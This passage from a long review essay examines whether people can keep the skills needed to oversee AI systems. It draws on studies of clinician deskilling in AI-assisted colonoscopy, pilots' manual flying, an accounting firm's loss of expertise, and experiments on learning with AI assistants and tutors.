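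Philosophers have a name for the policy of not trying. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it AI preemptionism, the view that a reliable system's answer should replace a person's own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. Its main support is the track record, since anyone who mixes their own judgement with that of a more reliable source risks lowering the accuracy of the result. Lange rejects the view because a system can overlook something that the person knows, and because its good record makes people assume that it has considered everything. On Lange's alternative, people defer by default but reconsider in four situations:

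- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the person has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

An institution could supply most of what an overseer needs for the first three, but the last depends on the overseer. A caseworker may learn in an interview that a claimant has just left a violent partner, a fact the software's form had no field for. The caseworker needs to know enough about benefits to see why this fact makes the software's recommendation unsafe in this case, but doesn't need to be more accurate than the software in general.

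Early experiments mostly supported the critics of overriding. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better at the task and improved it when the person was. This suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which is a reason to preserve skill. The AI systems tested are now several years old, so AI probably outperforms people at more tasks today.

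### Better than doctors, safer than drivers

Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026 and presented them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system works like a panel of doctors who propose, debate and check diagnoses. In the simulated cases, a doctor or AI system had to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 22% for physicians without reference materials and 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

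On these figures, physicians who routinely replaced the system's diagnoses with their own would clearly do harm. However, the system and the doctors worked separately, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a doctor reviews the system's answer. A doctor who could diagnose only a third of the cases might still recognise some of the 17% that the system got wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

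박 also relays a criticism from TechCrunch that the doctors were internists and general physicians, whereas specialists or teams would handle such cases in a hospital. Someone who knew only statistics could easily have missed this, which illustrates why an institution needs people with medical knowledge to judge its evidence. The criticism applies less to the emergency cases, which are closer to generalists' ordinary work.

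Driverless cars go further, because they have no driver on board to override them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. If that is right, putting an average driver back in control would injure many more people. But driverless cars can fail in ways that people rarely do. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company paused its driverless rides nationwide.

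The cars can have an excellent average over millions of miles and still handle a particular situation badly. Most human drivers who had just hit somebody would check where the person was before moving the car. A fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes. Hospitals can't tell from an 83% success rate alone whether the failures are spread across all patients or concentrated in a few rare diseases.

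A California regulator took Cruise's driverless cars off the road without needing officials who could drive better than the software, which supports the institutional approach. But driving errors like Cruise's happen in public. If diagnostic software missed the same rare disease in every hospital, a bystander might see nothing wrong, and only someone who knew the disease would notice.

### Adding independent judgements

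People can improve on a system's accuracy without overriding it if they make their own judgement first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

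The researchers calculated the alternative's results from existing data rather than testing it live. They used more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in 10 datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The alternative was more accurate than giving people AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People accepted correct advice that contradicted their first judgement only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was correct.

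The gain came entirely from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement and 17 points less than people working alone. An organisation that keeps people mainly to catch the AI's errors might therefore prefer the usual arrangement, even though it produces more errors overall. The alternative also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

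A tiebreak works only if the people are good at the task unaided. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, little better than chance, and the tiebreak did worse than AI advice that came with an explanation. If the software is right 90% of the time and all mistakes are independent, adding two people who are each right 70% of the time lowers the combined accuracy to about 87%. At 75% they make no difference, and at 80% they raise it to about 93%. As software improves, people have to be more accurate to add anything, and if their skills fade from lack of practice at the same time, they may drop below the level at which consulting them improves accuracy. That level may be higher in practice because real mistakes are rarely independent. For example, the same blurred scan can lead both the software and the people to the wrong answer.

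### Reasons for a human decision apart from accuracy

Green reviews several reasons besides accuracy for leaving some public decisions to people, so a more accurate machine would not settle who should decide. Officials often have to balance conflicting aims in circumstances no rule anticipated, and many people believe a decision about someone should respond to that person's situation. People who face an automated decision often get no notice of it and have no real way to inspect or challenge it. Many also find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them.

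The worry about inflexible rules is somewhat weaker now than when Green wrote, because a language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to details that a risk score would ignore. But the right to a hearing does not depend on how inflexible the software is. A claimant who tells a caseworker about leaving a violent partner is entitled to an answer from someone who can understand the point and change the decision. A caseworker who can no longer assess a claim without the software can listen but cannot give that answer. Not every decision needs a person with that ability from the start. Green notes an argument against a general right to a human decision, and an agency could automate routine approvals while giving anyone it refuses a proper appeal.

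Accountability is another reason for human control, because a machine cannot answer to society for what it does. Elish accepts this, but her concept of the moral crumple zone shows the danger of holding a junior official accountable for signing what the software produces. An agency's director, who chose the software and set the caseworkers' targets, is often a better person to hold responsible. The director doesn't need to know how to assess a claim, but does need evidence that the software works and that the people who hear appeals can still assess one. Because those people see only disputed cases, they may need regular experience of ordinary ones to recognise what is unusual about a claim.

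## Do experienced practitioners lose the skill?

How much unaided practice a radiologist or an appeals caseworker needs depends on how fast their skill fades without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's colon to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use software that draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers can measure doctors' unaided performance by turning the software off and counting how often they still find polyps, a kind of measurement that few occupations have.

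### Three studies with the software switched off

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI software in late 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the examination date then determined whether doctors used it, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

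After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The odds are the number of colonoscopies with a find divided by the number without one, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fell.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. These experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The change between the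 first and last phases was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12).

The seven less experienced doctors' polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It fell to 36.3% when they worked without it again, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between individual doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in this last phase, so the 36.3% figure is less certain than the others.

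*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a single centre in Japan that had the software in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The study matched 2,356 patients whose doctors used the software with 2,356 similar patients whose doctors did not. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept up a higher rate without it, and those below 25% showed no significant change.

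| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | High and low detectors, no novices |
| Comparison | Unaided work in the three months before and after AI arrived | Unaided work before and after a phase with AI | Unaided work over three years, in rooms without AI |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp that the doctor judges to be 5 mm or more | An adenoma |
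| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | 2,356 |
| Unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | No decline |

### Whether the studies conflict

The Polish and Norwegian results could both reflect the same modest fall, because the uncertainty around each is large. From a starting rate of 28.3%, the Norwegian interval runs from about 23% to 31% and the Polish interval from about 17% to 26%, so a fall to 24% or 25% would fit both. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.69 and 0.93 about 7% of the time. This is a rough calculation, since the studies count different things and only the Polish ratio takes account of the patients. The Norwegian result counts against a fall as large as Poland's six points, which would lie just outside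 its interval.

The studies may also have measured different losses. Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so if the Polish doctors had mainly stopped noticing very small adenomas, the same change in Norway would barely have shown up in the results. Consistent with this, the Polish doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (larger or more abnormal ones) per colonoscopy. But that rate is based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

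In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find it hard to reconcile genuine skill loss with the Polish study's secondary measures, which did not fall significantly. Their objection is reasonable for advanced adenomas. But the other measure they cite, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth is in line with the drop in the detection rate, and it only narrowly missed statistical significance.

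Differences between patients don't easily explain the Polish result either. Women made up 62% of patients before the software arrived and 55% afterwards. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate. But Zhou warns that the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects what they find.

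In the last phase in Norway, the experienced doctors saw fewer patients returning for checks after an earlier polyp or cancer. Doctors find large polyps in about half of these patients, compared with about a quarter of those who come because of symptoms. This change in the mix of patients would by itself have lowered detection by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly half of the small drop Pedersen and colleagues observed.

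The Japanese study seems the most reassuring, but it has no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, praises the study but notes that the research team included developers of the software. According to a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without the software. The letter attributes this to the software distracting doctors with trivial polyps. Sicker patients may also have ended up in the rooms without it despite the matching, in which case the steady detection rate there is weaker evidence that the doctors kept their skill.

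### How much practice the doctors lost

The Polish doctors performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, only 18% fewer than in the three months before. According to the argument about lost practice, skill fades because people stop doing the work, but it is hard to see how such a small reduction could lower the detection rate of doctors with an average of 28 years' experience by a fifth.

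Exposure to the software doesn't explain the difference between the countries either. The Polish doctors had the larger fall, but among the procedures the researchers counted, they averaged only about 39 each with the software, while the experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 180.

If the Polish drop is real, something faster than forgetting probably caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests two possible causes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). One is workload, since the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The other is a change of habit that affected the doctors' work when the software was off. This second explanation is plausible because, in an experiment Zhou describes, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance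 across the screen when the software was running. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark something with a box may search less actively when it is off.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in most of the doctors and pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". However, the 19 doctors each did about 40 procedures before the software and 34 after, too few to tell us much about any one of them. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also treats it as a signal from a single study, open to other explanations.

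A change of habit can reverse quickly, which would also help explain the Norwegian results. Pedersen and colleagues measured the last phase after they had removed the software completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests that the effect may disappear over time once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed an average of 174 procedures each in that phase, so their overall results could have hidden poor results in the first 20. They may also never have relied on the software much, since it did not improve their detection rate and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

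In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe such changes as "skill reallocation". A doctor with reliable software might focus less on spotting polyps and more on exposing every fold of the colon or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the software off.

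None of the three studies followed doctors who had gone years without working unaided, which is the situation the argument is about. The studies also measured how well doctors perform without the software, which is closer to taking over from it than to overseeing it day to day. A doctor overseeing the software has to find the polyps it misses while it is running. These may include serrated lesions, a type of polyp that looks quite different from an ordinary adenoma. The Polish study's detection rate excluded them, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the loss of skill could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

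### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have had decades of automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and had them fly with and without various automatic systems. The pilots had almost 18,000 hours of flight time on average. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.)

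The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft. During the arrival, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which none of them ever practised. Four did not set the correct final approach course. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all of them remembered how to tune and follow the radio beacons. They made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

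The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the errors but were often slow to work out what the errors meant or what to do about them, and a person overseeing an AI could fail in the same way.

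Casner and colleagues had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they inferred a decline from the fact that the pilots had once learned and passed tests in these skills. They also found that pilots made more navigation errors if their thoughts drifted more often. Their explanation is that pilots can keep the skill by closely following what the computer does, and lose it if they let their minds wander. If so, attentive supervision would be a form of practice. But people who daydream more may navigate worse regardless of how they spend their time in the cockpit.

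Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found less reassuring results for manual handling. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Two other simulator studies had similar results. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, found that practice and training affected manual flying among 57 pilots, and Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that manual handling was related to recent flying.

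These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation from the ideal path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still fly safely. The finding about recent practice supports the general approach of aviation rules that count recent landings, though long-haul and short-haul pilots were not randomly assigned to their routes and differ in more than practice.

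### Which skills fade first

Casner and colleagues partly repeated an older result. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

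The pattern extends beyond flying. Arthur and colleagues (1998) conducted a meta-analysis of research on unused skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the result: people lost skill faster in cognitive tasks and those that demand accuracy than in physical ones. This is a problem for the oversight of AI decisions, because assessing a claim or interpreting a scan is mostly cognitive work. Bainbridge stressed that manual control fades, but the knowledge operators need to work out what has gone wrong seems to fade faster.

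The laboratory results come from people who stopped practising completely, while most overseers still do some of the thinking. A radiologist who reviews software's findings looks at scans all day, which may preserve the skill if they search each image before looking at the software's marks.

### Seven years of automatic accounts

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe where people had handed over a cognitive task almost entirely to automation. The researchers interviewed the firm's accountants and managers to study automation in general, and learned of the skill erosion by chance. The task was accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery, which lose value over time. Firms in that country have to record this depreciation by one set of rules for their accounts and another for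 tax. Small differences between the two build up over the years and become difficult to trace if nobody keeps track of them.

In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and filled in the tax forms. It worked almost perfectly. The software could show the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. They sent its reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied the software's suggested reply.

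In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, and the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the old software had done so automatically. One accountant said that staff "didn't even know" they had to do this. The firm had to hire the software's makers to find and correct the errors, and its accountants slowly relearned the task by doing it.

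To protect itself, the firm had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But one of them recalled losing interest during the training sessions because the software already took care of everything. The expert left soon after the managers decided to drop the software, and the firm lost most of its remaining knowledge of the subject.

This study fits the argument about lost practice better than the colonoscopy studies do, because staff had left the core of the task to a machine for seven years. But it covers only one firm, and the researchers relied on what people remembered instead of testing them. Two of the accountants had joined around when the software arrived. They could handle ordinary cases but had never mastered difficult ones, so part of what looked like deskilling was skill they had never acquired. The study also doesn't show that the accountants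 missed errors while the software was running, since the software seems to have made hardly any.

### Whether people notice

The accountants did not notice that they had lost the knowledge. Rinta-Kahila writes in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the firm became aware of the problem only after a client found errors. As long as the software worked, the accountants' daily work did not depend on that knowledge, so nothing revealed the loss.

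Pilots seem to know that their skills have declined but not by how much. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 US airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres in a simulator without automation or a briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Average grades ranged from less than 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern) to 3.2 for takeoff. In a questionnaire, 79% of the pilots agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined. Yet all 30 agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and an aborted landing using only the basic instruments. An overseer of AI decisions who judged their own skills the same way would admit to being rusty but see no need for a refresher.

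Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of smaller ones, who make many. This doesn't fit well with Haslbeck and Hoermann's results, in which recent practice was important. But Gillen compared only 12 pilots with 18, and could easily have missed a real difference.

The speed of the loss is less clear. Four months without flying damaged the thinking skills of newly trained pilots. The Polish detection rate fell within three months, but probably not because the doctors had forgotten how to find adenomas. The accountants became unable to do the work at some point within seven years, but nobody knows when. No study has repeatedly tested the unaided performance of the same experienced people over several years of routine AI use and compared it with that of similar people who did not use AI.

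### A trial that would settle the question

Colonoscopy suits such a study because a laboratory can confirm what the doctor finds. Hospitals usually introduce new software at different times anyway, so researchers could randomise the order. Suppose 24 hospitals take part, and none has the software for the first six months. Six hospitals chosen at random then receive it, and six more follow every six months until all have it. The trial continues for a year after the last group receives the software. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial, and Sánchez mentions one that tested AI in stroke care at four centres. Until the last group receives the software, the hospitals still waiting show what would have happened without AI, including any seasonal changes or ordinary improvement by the doctors. The Polish and Norwegian studies had no such comparison.

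Every doctor would work with the software off on randomly chosen days throughout the trial. These days would test the doctors' unaided skill, but they would also give them practice, which could prevent the loss that researchers want to measure. The trial should therefore also vary the number of these days, so that some doctors might work unaided on half of their days and others on one day in 20. If only the doctors with less practice got worse, that would be strong evidence that lack of practice was the cause. If both groups got worse by the same amount as soon as the software arrived, a change of habit would be more likely.

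A simple comparison needs about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies before the software is introduced and another 3,400 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%. A real trial would need more, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed just over 1,000 in each phase, enough to reliably detect a fall of about five percentage points, but not three. Researchers should also record advanced adenomas, serrated lesions and inspection time, to tell which kinds of growth doctors are missing and whether haste is the reason.

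AI-off days only test whether doctors can do the task without the software, so the trial also needs to test whether they can oversee it. Twice a year, doctors could watch recorded colonoscopies with known polyps, some with the software's boxes and some without. In a few of the recordings with boxes, the researchers would remove the box from a real polyp to see whether doctors find what the software missed, or put one around normal tissue to see whether they reject its mistakes. Doctors would also have to mark anything else they considered suspicious, so that researchers could count false alarms.

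At the end, hospitals chosen by lottery would switch the software off for two months, and researchers would report each doctor's first 20 procedures separately from the later ones. If performance dipped but recovered within days, that would suggest a habit, which a hospital could correct with a short refresher before doctors had to work alone. A loss that lasted the full two months would be much more serious, because patients would be at risk throughout an outage.

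Some people might object that AI-off days withhold useful software from patients, but it is unclear how much the software helps them. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used such software and 36.7% when they did not. But the American Gastroenterological Association has made no recommendation for or against it, because its effect on cancer and deaths is so uncertain, and Zhou's hospital stopped using it after a trial showed no benefit. Budzyń and colleagues add that doctors in the randomised trials may have done worse than usual without the software because they had become used to it, which would exaggerate its benefit. A staggered trial would test that too, since doctors at the hospitals still waiting for the software would never have worked with it.

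The researchers should also withhold individual scores from employers. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that airline pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor their flights. Doctors who feared for their jobs might likewise prepare for the recordings or take unusual care on AI-off days, which would make their scores overstate how well they normally work without the software.

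## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill?

Most of the doctors, pilots and accountants in those studies learned the job before a machine took over part of it. A radiologist who starts training after the hospital has bought scan-reading software may never learn to read a scan alone. Bainbridge worried about this later generation, and once the older staff retire, every overseer will belong to it. Researchers have begun to test for this problem by giving AI to some learners but not others, then comparing what the two groups can do without it.

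### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request.

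Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code, and did not test writing code. The quiz therefore comes closer to testing oversight than most measures of unaided performance.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI. The paper reports this as 17%, although it is nearer 15% of the total. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, gives the averages as about 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group). That is a large effect, but with only 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly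 faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

The number of errors each group ran into probably explains much of the difference. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Some of these errors arise from the way Trio works, so fixing them requires learning something about it. The groups differed most on the questions about finding errors, which is the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most.

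Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
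| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used the AI in the last three ways did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. People who already understand a subject tend to ask better questions about it, so an employer who told everyone to ask for explanations might see less benefit than the table suggests.

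Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Participants who used AI scored lower at every level of experience. The experiment shows that competent programmers can finish a job with AI while learning little about a new tool, but not what happens to people who have never learned to program.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

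*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The second trial repeated this with a test beforehand, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

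| Trial | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped (after losing AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied its answers. In the second trial, they excluded people based on the pretest instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

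In that second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which never had AI and solved 77%. The few who had AI but ignored it solved 89%, although they had practised unaided just as the comparison group had. They were presumably more able or more determined from the start, although the easy pretest did not show this. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

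These adults could already do simple fractions and would not have forgotten how in 15 minutes. Those who used AI got less practice on the harder problems. They may also have lost interest when the AI was removed, since their pay did not depend on getting answers right. *When AI performs, what remains?* also warns that a drop in performance straight after AI is withdrawn may reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone later, so the effect could have worn off within hours.

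*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar drop with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once the help was gone. How much of the reasoning they still did themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked.

### Trials in which learners gained

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in a similar experiment. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some were given access to GPT-4o, the model used in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations),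 and they also wrote better essays without AI.

The instructions and pay may explain part of the difference. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them all the same. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on performance. An employer who measures trainees by output gives them incentives like the programmers'. The students also learned facts and concepts, while the programmers had to produce working code.

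Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The 9% who had it write for them handed in better essays that day but had no such advantage a week later. Like the programmers, the students chose how to use AI.

AI tutors are designed to make that choice for the learner by withholding answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews several trials of them. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 during maths practice. With unrestricted access, students' practice marks rose by 48%, but their later exam marks were 17% lower than those of students who never had it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as in a well-designed class, as measured by a test straight afterwards. Henkel and colleagues (2024)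 tested a WhatsApp maths tutor in 11 schools in Ghana and found gains of about 0.36 standard deviations from two sessions a week.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors for 165 British pupils. Pupils with AI tutors then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors. A human expert vetted the AI's messages before pupils saw them, so the trial tested a supervised AI tutor. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) also reports better written answers in science at GCSE, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The tutor's maker paid for that evaluation, and some pupils dropped out.

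Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than pupils in the usual remedial lessons, which is about the same gain as the website produces without AI. The pupils hardly used the tutor. In the second year, the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. A tutor that doesn't give answers protects learning only if people use it, and a trainee with a deadline can usually open another program that gives the answers.

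People in the trials tended to learn less when the AI did the part of the work they were meant to learn, and more when it gave explanations, asked them questions or corrected their mistakes. The trials therefore don't support a general claim that people who learn with AI fail to learn. Office software mostly does the work for its users, because its buyers want the work done.

### Never-skilling in medicine

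A student who has AI produce every diagnosis may pass from year to year without learning enough to notice a wrong one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces the term for this, "never-skilling", to Berzin and Topol, writing in *The Lancet* in 2025, and credits Ke and colleagues (2026) with developing it for medical education. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, argues that the fault then lies with the school, which let the student advance on work that depended on the AI.

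Quinn explains that Ke and colleagues rely on learning theories and early signs from outside medicine. One theory holds that difficulties during practice slow people down at first but make what they learn last longer. Another, the expertise-reversal effect, holds that guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or distracting to experts. On its own, the second theory is a reason to give beginners more help. It supports the worry about AI that supplies answers, but gives much less support to a worry about AI that explains them.

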